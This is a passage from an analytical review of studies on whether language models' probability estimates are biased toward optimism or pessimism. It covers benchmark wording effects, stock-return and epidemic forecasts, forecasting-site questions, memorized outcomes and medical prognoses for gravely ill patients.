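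Negative wording may also affect the probabilities that models give. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote down its probabilities, it overestimated statements containing "not" by 4.6 points and plain statements by only 0.9. In OptimismBench, the good outcome tends to have the plain wording ("passes the exam") and the bad outcome the negative wording ("does not pass the exam"). A model that overestimates negative statements more than plain ones would therefore overestimate failure and have a positive Skew. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 gave higher probabilities to failure than to success, which could reflect either this effect or pessimism about the scenarios. Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding pairs such as "relapses" and "does not relapse", where the bad outcome has the plain wording.

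"Acquiescence" shouldn't replace "optimism" as the settled explanation, because models don't reliably say yes. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts that offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and reworded them as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models he tested chose the second option more often when they had to express it as "no", with increases of 31% to 203%. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, where "no" meant agreement. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. These models are older than those in OptimismBench, and a habit of saying "no" doesn't necessarily lower the numbers a model writes down. A positive Skew shows with certainty only that the two answers add up to too much.

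The habit may also be disappearing. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 how likely Donald Trump was to win a given state in the 2020 election, and how likely Joe Biden was. The two answers added up to almost exactly 100%. When people answered the same questions before the election, their totals differed from 100% by an average of 25 percentage points.

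That result makes GPT-5 look better than it should, however. The model could see its seven most recent answers, and these questions were among the first six, so it could always subtract its earlier answer from 100. The models in OptimismBench couldn't do this.

Newer models also seem consistent on simple checks of this kind. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems with exact answers that they had to work out from records in the prompt. Nearly all passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of all the possible explanations added up to 100%. If these models scored close to zero on OptimismBench, it would mean that they had become more consistent, but they could still be too hopeful.

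Cho and Koshiyama haven't tested people on their scenarios, so the results also can't show that models inherited optimism. The election study reports only how far people were from 100%, not whether they were over or under, and no one has published a human Skew to compare with the models'.

### Giving the model something to hope for

A better way to test for wishful thinking is to keep the question the same and change how much the outcome matters. A tendency to say yes would raise every probability equally, so it couldn't produce a difference between welcome and unwelcome outcomes.

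In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. The four settings were drawing a ball from an urn, an approaching hurricane, an American football game and a match of quidditch, the sport in Harry Potter. Each prompt gave the result of a simulation, for example that a blue ball came up in 50% of 100 trials. This percentage was 25%, 50% or 75%, and the outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable. Some prompts gave the model no role, some asked it to imagine itself in the situation, and some gave it a character, such as a 45-year-old professional named Taylor who lives in Florida.

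In most conditions, the models repeated the stated figure. None showed wishful thinking about the urn. The clearest exceptions were two models that played characters in the sports settings when the stated chance was 50%:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7, on football, gave an average of 66.5% when the outcome was highly desirable and 40.0% when it was highly undesirable.
- DeepSeek V3, on quidditch, gave 62.5% and 33.0%.

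The effects are large, and the estimates moved in both directions from the neutral answer of 50%, as expected from wishful thinking. When the stated chance was 25%, DeepSeek V3 gave 40.0% for the desirable outcome and 16.5% for the undesirable one. When it was 75%, the model gave 82.5% and 26%. The last figure is so close to the 25% chance of the opposite result that DeepSeek V3 may sometimes have estimated that result instead.

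Wishful thinking should be easier when the evidence is weak. To test this, Yongsatianchot and Marsella varied the number of simulated trials from 100 to 10,000, but the number made no difference. A careful reader might ignore the change too, because 100 trials are already enough to make 50% a reasonable estimate.

Their second experiment used only the urn, with a stated chance of 50% based on ten trials. They tested six more models, including several that reason at length before answering, and tried stronger instructions. Some prompts told the model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide its actions. Others added that the character felt "really hopeful about the outcome". Wishful thinking now appeared in three models:

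| Model | Desirable outcome | Undesirable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with extended reasoning | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Claude Opus 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 also gave probabilities above 50% when the character was hopeful but had nothing at stake, and their written explanations mentioned feeling optimistic. The simplest interpretation is that the models were following instructions to act like a hopeful person. They had probably learned from human text how such a person would answer, but they used this only when the prompt called for it.

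Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast their results with older experiments in which people showed wishful thinking even about abstract games of chance. Later researchers found that effect hard to reproduce, so the human evidence is weaker than the contrast suggests. A model that doesn't rate a blue ball as more likely when drawing one would win a prize may be behaving much as people do.

The experiment is also an easy test because every prompt stated the probability, so a model could pass by copying it, as in OptimismBench's control questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a parent's cancer usually describes symptoms, scan results and hopes, and the model has to estimate the probability itself. Yongsatianchot and Marsella did not test health outcomes, and the lowest probability they used was 25%.

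The results for characters matter more for products that give a model a personality. A company that tells its chatbot to be a devoted companion who shares the user's hopes is using a prompt quite like those that produced wishful thinking. The optimism appeared when the prompt gave the model a part in the events, as in the slot-machine games that Schubert and colleagues gave to Claude.

### Comparing the model with someone else

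In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models, nearly all from 2024, for 30 biases, using 1,000 test cases per bias. The optimism test was a chatbot version of Weinstein's comparison. A model read about a good or bad situation in a manager's working life and chose a likelihood from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, once for an unspecified person and once for itself.

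GPT-4o scored 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that gave another person a 60% chance of success and itself a 70% chance would get about the same score, so the difference was small. In a related test, the prompt said that an activity succeeds 50% of the time, put the model in charge of it and asked for the model's chance of success. GPT-4o scored 0.15 for estimating its chance above the stated rate. Some of those prompts added that the model knew the activity well, which could be a fair reason to expect better-than-average results.

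These scores are even harder to interpret than Weinstein's, because a single model has no class average to compare with. A model that rates itself above an unspecified manager might be right. It is also unclear what the question would mean for a program in some situations, such as a promotion or burnout.

The scoring formula also exaggerates differences when the chances are low. In most of their tests, Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer. If a model gives someone else a 90% chance of success and itself 100%, the score is (100 − 90) / 100, or 0.1. If it gives the other person 0% and itself 10%, the score is (10 − 0) / 10, or 1.0, the highest possible. The second score is ten times the first, although both pairs of answers are one step apart on the answer scale.

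## Model forecasts checked against markets, epidemics and world events

Researchers can calculate a signed error for forecasts of real events, but they sometimes calculate it for "yes" answers instead of good news. Another problem with tests on past events is that the model's training data may include the outcomes.

### Stock returns

The clearest optimistic error comes from the stock market. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed stock. They asked it to forecast the next month's return and to give a low value that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below and a high value that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The 485 usable answers cover randomly chosen stocks and months between 1926 and 2023.

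| Monthly return | Low (10th percentile) | Expected or average | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's forecasts | −10.8% | 2.0% | 10.3% |
| The same stocks' past returns | −10.7% | 1.4% | 14.1% |

The stocks returned 1.1% on average in the following month, so GPT-4o's forecasts were too high by about 0.9 percentage points. Monthly returns vary so much that this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.11), although Chen and colleagues report that an earlier run with 10,000 prompts found a highly significant difference. The forecasts were also 0.6 points above the average of the past returns in the prompt, a gap far larger than chance would produce.

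GPT-4o was too optimistic about the average month but too pessimistic about the best ones. About 19% of actual returns were above its high value, when only 10% should have been, while 11% were below its low value. GPT-4o therefore underestimated the chance of a large gain, which an optimistic investor would be expected to overestimate. The midpoint between its low and high values was slightly below zero, compared with 1.7% for the past returns.

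Chen and colleagues think the high average comes partly from a reluctance to forecast a loss, since fewer than 1% of the expected returns were negative. This can't explain much, because fewer than 5% of the stocks had a past average below 0.25%, so there were few negative forecasts to avoid. The optimism was also greatest for stocks with poor histories, and it grew for forecasts further ahead. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave 4.11%. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $12,600 in ten years, compared with about $520 at the past average of 1.38%.

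Changing the chart format reversed the direction of the error. Given a line chart of the past year's prices, GPT-4o forecast returns below the stock's average. Given a bar chart of returns, it forecast returns above that average. The two sets of forecasts differed by 1.76 points a month, twice the original signed error. In an earlier experiment by Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, people were instead more hopeful after seeing prices than after seeing returns. A general preference for good news wouldn't depend on the type of chart, and a bias copied from people should shift in the same direction as theirs when the chart changes.

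### Investors and GPT-4o on the same tasks

People make similar errors when they forecast stock returns, and some of their errors are worse. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers gave ranges meant to contain the market's return 80% of the time. Those ranges contained it 36% of the time, while GPT-4o's ranges for single stocks contained the return 69% of the time. They also cite a study by Hartzmark and Sussman in which investors who saw past returns still forecast too high an average. Assigning probabilities to a set of possible returns, instead of naming one figure, reduced the investors' error but not GPT-4o's.

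The closest comparison used Forcerank, a website that ran contests in which people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do in the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks in 1,283 of these contests, using only the previous 12 weeks of returns. If one stock had risen 10 percentage points more than another in the latest week, GPT-4o ranked it about 3.9 places higher on average, and people ranked it about 1.3 places higher. Both were extrapolating, or expecting recent trends to continue. This was a poor strategy because returns tended to reverse over the next few weeks.

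The people could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the returns and so had to rely on them more. The gap between 3.9 and 1.3 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o exaggerated a human habit threefold. People also reacted much more strongly to a bad week than to a good one, whereas GPT-4o reacted slightly more strongly to the good week.

Extrapolation is also different from optimism. A ranking can't be too optimistic overall, because moving one item up moves another down. A model that overreacts to recent returns will forecast too high after good months and too low after bad ones, so its errors should roughly cancel across randomly chosen months. GPT-4o's high average forecast therefore needs another explanation. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned optimism from human writing, but they could not test this.

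*ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, makes broader claims than the study. It attributes the high forecasts to language models in general and links the optimism to Weinstein's work. But Weinstein's students were rating their own lives, while GPT-4o had no personal stake in the stocks. The study also tested other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only on whether the whole market would rise or fall. They extrapolated much as GPT-4o did, but the study did not ask them for expected returns, which are the basis for the finding of optimism.

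### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable models usually forecast better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an exception for quantities that grow at an accelerating rate and may then abruptly stop growing. They compared up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each to forecast five percentiles of the outcome, from the 10th to the 90th.

The paper's cleanest test used 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 days of rising case numbers, without being told what the numbers represented, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. After day 60, a simulated public-health measure slowed the spread and cases fell. More capable models tended to make worse forecasts. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where +1 means the more capable model always did better. But for series that grew in a straight line and then dropped, the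 correlation was +0.61.

Arithmetic explains much of this. If cases rise by 10% a day, another 210 days of the same growth multiplies them almost 500-million-fold. A strong model detects the exponential growth and raises the high end of its forecast to match, but leaves the low end about where it was. A weak model that misses the pattern and forecasts a straight line will be wrong by much less when the epidemic ends.

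Merrill and colleagues found the same relationship in real data, and whether the error is good or bad news depends on what is growing.

| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy | What a forecast that is too high means |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 | Pessimism |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 | Pessimism |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from the end of 2005 | −0.67 | Optimism for owners, pessimism for buyers |
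| Measles in US states, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 | Pessimism |

Optimism bias would lower forecasts for infections and raise forecasts for house prices, whereas extending a rising trend raises both. Someone who studied only the housing data could easily conclude that the models had learned optimism from the property boom, even though they would have made the same error when forecasting an epidemic.

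The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases show how this failure happens but not how often, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that the growth had stopped. The measles data are better for judging how often it happens, because they cover 1,339 outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, both mild and severe. The more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (+0.64) and became less accurate than weaker models only at longer range. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no such reversal.

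Telling models what the numbers represented didn't reliably improve their forecasts. Naming the country and start date restored the advantage of capable models on COVID-19 but made no difference on hyperinflation. The models could often recognize the crisis, since four that Merrill and colleagues questioned in a separate test identified it in 46 of 48 answers. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend and gave middle estimates about seven million times too high.

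### When most forecasts are too low and the average error is too high

The study reports in an appendix that the models expected too few measles cases for most outbreaks, which is an optimistic error. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes were below the models' 90th-percentile forecasts, when 90% should have been, and only 10% were below their median forecasts, when half should have been. The error was smaller in more capable models, whose 90th-percentile forecasts came closer to covering 90% of outcomes.

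The scoring rule explains how these models could still do worse. To score a high value *q* against an outcome *y*, researchers use

penalty = 0.9 × (y − q) if the outcome is higher

penalty = 0.1 × (q − y) if the outcome is lower

If an outbreak reaches 500 cases, a high value of 300 gets a penalty of 0.9 × 200 = 180 points, while a high value of 100,000 gets 0.1 × 99,500 = 9,950 points, about as much as 55 of the smaller misses. A model that made the smaller miss in 55 outbreaks and the larger one in a single outbreak would be optimistic about nearly every outbreak, yet its average signed error would be strongly pessimistic. Studies of explosive growth therefore have to report how often forecasts were too high or too low as well as the average error.

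The results are different for yes-or-no questions. When Merrill and colleagues turned the measles forecasts into probabilities that cases would exceed a given number, the more capable models did better at every threshold tested. A probability can't miss by more than 100 points, so an absurdly high forecast adds no more error than a moderately high one. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so they would not detect such extreme overestimates. Whether capability is a liability depends on whether the user needs to know that an outbreak will be large or how large it could get.

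### The Llama comparison

Commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what causes the overshooting. Merrill and colleagues therefore tested four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 100 simulated epidemics. They used models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), each before and after post-training. The models made their forecasts by continuing the list of case numbers.

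At 210 days, post-training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. In the median epidemic, it barely changed the smaller model's error but multiplied the larger model's by about 34. Greater size also increased the error in the base models. At 16 days, neither post-training nor size had much effect, and on straight-line growth, post-training almost never increased the error tenfold.

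This is unusually direct evidence that post-training can change a forecast and not only its tone. Alur and colleagues had suspected that RLHF makes models hedge, but here post-training made the models commit more firmly to a trend. Meta's post-training combines several methods, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Continuing a bare list of numbers is also an odd use of a model that Meta had trained to answer questions. Since more cases are bad news, the result isn't evidence that post-training makes forecasts more optimistic.

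### Which human errors shrink in larger models

These results seem to conflict with those of Bini and colleagues, whose larger models made fewer of the errors people make about probability and forecast number series almost correctly, but the tasks differed. Bini and colleagues told the models that each series came from a stable process, while in Merrill's epidemics the process changed after the last number the models saw. Being better at finding patterns will make a model's forecasts more accurate if the pattern continues, but less accurate if it changes.

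GPT-4o's errors only partly fit this account. Bini and colleagues count GPT-4o among the smaller models, which overestimated how long trends would last. Chen and colleagues found the same fault when they gave it simulated market returns. It weighted the latest month almost as heavily when high returns tended to be followed by low ones as when they tended to persist. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro put similar weight on recent returns in real market data, so size alone probably doesn't remove this tendency.

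Bini and colleagues based their conclusion that larger models have more humanlike preferences partly on six questions. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of them, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. In a separate task, models looked at charts of stock prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models were influenced more by how striking the chart looked, which also influences people. So a large model could estimate a company's chances correctly and still give investment advice that is swayed by a striking chart. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the tasks tested whether a model exaggerates the chance of an outcome because the outcome is good.

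### A lean toward "yes"

Most forecasts of world events answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treaty will be signed by June. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 already settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to three language models. GPT-4o overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12 percentage points, Claude Sonnet by 7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 14.

This is a signed error, but "yes" can mean a ceasefire or an invasion. Let *a* be a model's general lean toward "yes" and *b* its lean toward good outcomes. Then

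average error when "yes" is good news = a + b

average error when "yes" is bad news = a − b

and half the difference between the two averages is *b*. Spiro's models had an average error of about +11 points. If this came from +15 on good events and +7 on bad ones, they were optimistic by 4 points. If it came from +7 and +15, they were pessimistic by 4. Spiro sorted the questions by subject and not by whether "yes" was welcome, so the data as published can't distinguish these cases. Someone could relabel the questions in a day or two. The good and bad events would need to be about equally common, so that hedging cancels out.

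*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, a 2026 study of prediction markets, comes closer to such a split because it covers one kind of event. Traders on the betting site Polymarket overestimated the chance of Russia capturing particular territory by an average of 3.5 points, compared with what happened. Language models given no news also overestimated it, by 2.0 points. These errors are pessimistic for anyone hoping that Ukraine would hold its ground. But only 3 of the 65 markets ended in "yes", so the floor problem applies.

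News made this lean worse. When extra context moved the models toward predicting a capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, whereas moves in the other direction were informative. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) describes two similar failures in forecasts of events from 2025. In one, a model correctly rated it unlikely that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, then reversed its forecast after being given news of record highs. In the other, US tariffs on China were correctly rated unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, until the model was given headlines that called such a rise likely. The news pushed both forecasts toward "yes", even though most investors would welcome a share rally but not a tariff rise. The tendency of news reports to focus on things that might happen may be enough to explain this.

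Karkar and Chopra's wider figures are less useful. On geopolitics, they report that GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If the model had always given its chosen answer at least a 50% chance, its score could have been no worse than 0.34. The models seem to have sometimes given the chance of "yes" and sometimes their confidence in the answer, since one "no" in the paper's examples comes with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85.

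### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Spiro also argues that the three models inherited their errors from people. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of "yes" most in the same subjects as the models did later. On technology, the users' forecasts were too high by 25.0 points and the models' by 24.9. Across five subjects, the correlation between the users' and models' errors was 0.87 for questions from before the release and −0.28 for later ones.

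That is weak evidence that models inherit the bias. With only five subjects, the correlation of 0.87 narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.053), and it depends heavily on 16 early technology questions. Without technology, the correlation across the other four subjects falls to 0.55.

A deeper problem with comparing errors this way is that people's and models' forecasts are scored against the same outcomes. If technology produced fewer breakthroughs than anyone could reasonably have expected, both groups would look too hopeful about technology even if neither had learned from the other. Spiro also gives only one set of model errors for both periods, and 199 of the 259 questions come from the earlier one. The models' figures therefore share more outcomes with the early human forecasts than with the later ones, which could help explain why the resemblance disappeared.

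The same problem affects Spiro's main result, that the three models' errors correlate at 0.77 on average. Imagine two forecasters who guess at random, independently of each other and of the truth. The correlation between their errors is

variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of guesses)

If half the questions end in "yes", the outcomes have a variance of 0.25. Random guesses with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points have a variance of 0.04. The errors of two forecasters who guess independently would then have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. Real forecasters do better than random guessing, so this isn't a precise benchmark, but a correlation of 0.77 alone doesn't show that the models share a bias. A better test would compare the forecasts separately for questions that ended in "yes" and in "no".

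The models probably resemble one another, since much of their training text overlaps. Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work, but didn't calculate the correlation among humans for these questions.

### Memorised outcomes

A model tested on old events may remember the answer. Economists call this look-ahead bias, because the forecaster has information from the future. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) separates how well a model has memorized an outcome from how much it uses that memory when it makes a forecast. In a simple version of the idea, let *p* be the forecast the model would have made honestly, *y* the outcome and *m* the weight of memory. The stated forecast is (1 − m) × p + m × y, so

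error = (1 − m) × (p − y)

If *m* is one half in every case, memory will make a model that is 20 points too optimistic appear only 10 points too optimistic, and it will partly mask the model's other errors too.

Spiro argues for this reason that leaked answers make the measured bias too small and can't create one. That holds only if the model has memorized good and bad outcomes equally well. Consider 100 companies that each have a 30% chance of surviving, and a model that would forecast 30% for all of them without leaked answers. Suppose it gives the memorized outcome a weight of 50% for the 30 survivors, which people still write about, and 10% for the 70 failures. It will then forecast 65% for the survivors and 27% for the failures. The average is 38%, so an unbiased model looks 8 points too optimistic. If the model had memorized spectacular bankruptcies better than quiet survivals, it would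 look too pessimistic.

Removing suspicious questions doesn't solve the problem that models may already know the outcomes. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. Without them, the models' Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25, where always answering 50% would score 0.25. But the filter removes only successes, so it was bound to make the models look worse. The human forecasts also worsened, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though people made them before the events, so some of the flagged questions must have been easy.

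Testing a model only on events after its training data ends is better, if the researchers get the dates right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used 3,000 Polymarket questions and treated those settled on or after June 30, 2025 as new to the models. On these, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from forecasting the overall rate of "yes" outcomes for every question. But the paper lists training end dates of July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four, so they could have read about some of the outcomes. Claude Opus 4.1, the one model without this problem, had the best score.

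Memory still had some effect on the results. The Claude models did at least as well on heavily traded events as on obscure ones among the older questions, but did worse on the heavily traded events among the newer questions. Famous events are apparently hard to predict, but models can easily remember how the older ones turned out. Tests of optimism that draw on well-known recoveries, rescues or bankruptcies are therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge an ordinary case.

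Financial researchers have particular reason to look for such effects, because a model that remembers past prices can appear skilled at trading. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites work in which much of the profit from trading on language models' forecasts disappeared after researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and for the omission of failed companies. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses several checks, including a portfolio built only from what the model remembers about past currency returns. If trading on the model's forecasts earns no more than that portfolio, the forecasts may reflect only memory.

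Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by removing the stocks' names. They also repeated the ranking task with returns from 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended, and found about the same extrapolation. They didn't repeat the forecasts of expected returns, where the optimism appeared. Merrill's epidemics are even less exposed to the problem because they were simulated, so no model's training data could have described them.

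Tests that use unlabelled numbers are the best at ruling out memorized answers but the least able to detect optimism, because the model can't tell whether a rising number means more infections or more profit. Questions about named people, companies and countries avoid this problem, but researchers have to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the answers and then wait for the outcomes.

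## Model prognoses for gravely ill patients

Private hospital records avoid this trade-off. Survival is plainly the good outcome, researchers already know who died, and a model can't have memorized records that the hospital never published. Prognosis is also the closest available test of the daughter's question, although most of the patients in these studies had far better odds than 2%.

### How well doctors predict death

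Model prognoses are usually compared with those of doctors, who have a reputation for being too hopeful. Much of that reputation rests on *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (Christakis and Lamont, 2000). The researchers telephoned 343 doctors who had just referred 468 patients to hospices in Chicago and asked how long each patient would live. Only 20% of the forecasts came within about a third of the true figure, while 63% were too long and 17% too short. The doctors were talking to researchers, so they weren't softening the news for a patient.

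The paper also reports that doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, but this figure exaggerates the typical error because it is the average of each forecast divided by the patient's actual survival. A patient who dies one day after a 30-day forecast contributes a ratio of 30. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that the median forecast in the same study was 77 days and the median survival was 24 days, about a third as long.

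Even an unbiased doctor can look too optimistic on this kind of test. Suppose the patients in a group all have the same risk of dying every day and live for 30 days on average. A few live much longer than the rest, so half die within 21 days. A doctor who correctly predicts the 30-day average for every patient would count as too optimistic about 49% of them and too pessimistic about 26%, by Christakis and Lamont's definitions. The doctors in their study were too optimistic more often than that, so some of the optimism is probably real.

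Other studies of survival-time forecasts mostly agree. *Multidisciplinary clinical prediction of survival* (Shahzad, Baracos and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,776 forecasts that staff from eleven disciplines made for 944 Canadian cancer patients. Of these, 47% were too long and 22% too short. When palliative care physicians overestimated, they were typically off by 47 days, compared with 161 days for pharmacists.

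The main contrary evidence came from SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients. Lamont and Christakis (1999), in *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, had argued that doctors are too optimistic both in "foreseeing", their private estimate of a patient's prognosis, and in "foretelling", what they tell the patient. Zhong and Lynn (1999), in *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, checked the claim about foreseeing against SUPPORT's records of 1,757 patients with advanced cancer, whose doctors had estimated their chances of surviving two months and six months. On average, the doctors' estimates and those of SUPPORT's statistical model were almost identical to actual survival. When the doctors disagreed with the model, they were as likely to be more pessimistic as more optimistic.

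Zhong and Lynn suggested that doctors might do better when asked for a probability than for a date. Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) analyzed the PiPS2 study, which supports this suggestion, in *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*. Clinicians in the study answered both kinds of question about the same 1,833 people with incurable cancer. On average, doctors put the chance of surviving 30 days at 58.2% and nurses put it at 59.8%, and 60.3% of the patients survived that long. But when a doctor and a nurse jointly chose "days", "weeks" or "months", they overestimated survival for 503 patients and underestimated it for 194.

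The second result could also occur without optimism. In PiPS2, 22% of patients lived for days, 33% for weeks and 45% for months. A clinician who knew only those percentages and always picked the most likely answer would say "months" for everyone, which would be too long for 55% of patients and never too short.

Doctors also seem to do well when asked for a range. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), oncologists estimated how long the shortest-lived 10%, the middle and the longest-lived 10% of similar patients would survive, and their estimates were well calibrated. A model that gives probabilities is therefore more fairly compared with doctors' probabilities, which show little or no optimism.

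### GPT-4's forecasts after cardiac arrest and stroke

Many medical studies of language models can't show whether the forecasts are too optimistic, because they report only how well the model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged. *Outcome Prediction Using Multi-Modal Information* reports AUCs of 0.76 and 0.73 for GPT-4's five-year survival forecasts for 163 patients, but those forecasts could still have been far too high or far too low. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025), a review, also compares models mostly on AUC and similar scores.

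A few studies report enough detail to show whether the model's errors were optimistic or pessimistic. The largest of the early ones is *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model* (Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues, 2024). It gave GPT-4 sixteen facts about each of 713 patients in a Swiss intensive care unit, such as age, heart rhythm and how long resuscitation took. GPT-4's estimates of the risk of dying in hospital averaged 44%, close to the actual rate of 43%. Its estimates of the risk of a poor neurological outcome, which includes death, averaged 61%, which was 7 points more pessimistic than the actual rate of 54%.

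GPT-4 also answered yes or no to each question, and those answers seem to show a different pattern. It predicted death for only 229 patients when 309 died, which looks optimistic, but a poor neurological outcome for 506 when 387 had one, which looks very pessimistic. Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can produce both errors. A forecaster who correctly gave every patient a 43% risk of death would predict no deaths, and one who correctly gave every patient a 54% risk of a poor outcome would predict a poor outcome for everyone.

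These deaths are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's prognoses, because they depend partly on doctors' own predictions. Amacher and colleagues note that most patients who die in intensive care after a cardiac arrest do so because doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. If the doctors are sometimes too pessimistic, some of those patients might have recovered, and a model that matches the death rate may be just as pessimistic as the doctors.

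For patients with less deadly conditions, GPT-4 was much gloomier. Shmilovitch, Katson and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, gave it the records of 100 stroke patients in Haifa, of whom 13 died within 90 days. Its average risk was 55.1% for those who died and 31.5% for those who lived. The average for all 100 is

0.13 × 55.1% + 0.87 × 31.5% ≈ 35%

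That is 22 percentage points too high. GPT-4 did rank the patients better than two specialized models, the result emphasized in the paper, but a family given GPT-4's estimate would have heard a risk of death nearly three times the real one.

Two versions of GPT-4 can also disagree about the same patients. Lehmann, Vychopen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, studied 100 people in Leipzig whose surgeons had removed part of the skull to relieve swelling after a massive stroke. Of these patients, 26 died in hospital. The researchers asked each model three times whether the patient would survive to discharge. GPT-4 predicted death at least twice for 25 patients, close to the actual number of deaths. The newer GPT-4o predicted death all three times for 66. Giving GPT-4o treatment guidelines and trial results reduced that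 number to 36, still more than actually died. Judging by the accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper, one of its tables has its column headings swapped.

After seeing who had lived, the researchers chose how many "yes" answers would count as a prediction of survival, which makes the models look more accurate than they were. But that can't explain GPT-4o's pessimism, because they already counted a single "yes" out of three as a prediction of survival. Both models also answered "no" 87% to 100% of the time when asked whether patients would recover beyond being bedridden and needing constant care. About 60% of the patients were alive a year later, so the one-year answers could be right only if most of those survivors were that badly disabled.

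### Newer models are gloomy too

These GPT-4 models are now old, but two studies from 2026 also found pessimism. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 patients in intensive care with a brain hemorrhage. In hospital, 86 of them (19.7%) died. The paper doesn't give the average forecast, but its accuracy figures at two cutoffs let us work out a minimum. With the simplest prompt, the model gave 34% of patients a risk of at least 86%, and another 20% a risk between 50% and 86%. Even if every forecast were as low as those limits allow, the average would be

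0.34 × 86% + 0.20 × 50% + 0.46 × 0% ≈ 39%

This is about twice the true death rate. Of the roughly 149 patients with a forecast of 86% or more, only 65 (44%) died. The same calculation gives minimum averages of 30% to 47% for the other three prompts. The prompt with the highest minimum included example patients who had all died, which may have made the forecasts worse.

Kuo and colleagues didn't test calibration, and they warn against treating the outputs as calibrated risks. The warning is reasonable, because they asked the model for a number representing the "relative" likelihood of death and gave it all 435 patients in one batch. Still, a doctor who saw "0.86" next to a patient's name would probably read it as an 86% chance of dying.

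Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on cancer in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*. They turned the records of patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer into short written descriptions. GPT-5.6-Sol then estimated each patient's chance of being alive at six-month intervals up to ten years. They used one public and one private set of records, so memorization is unlikely to explain the results.

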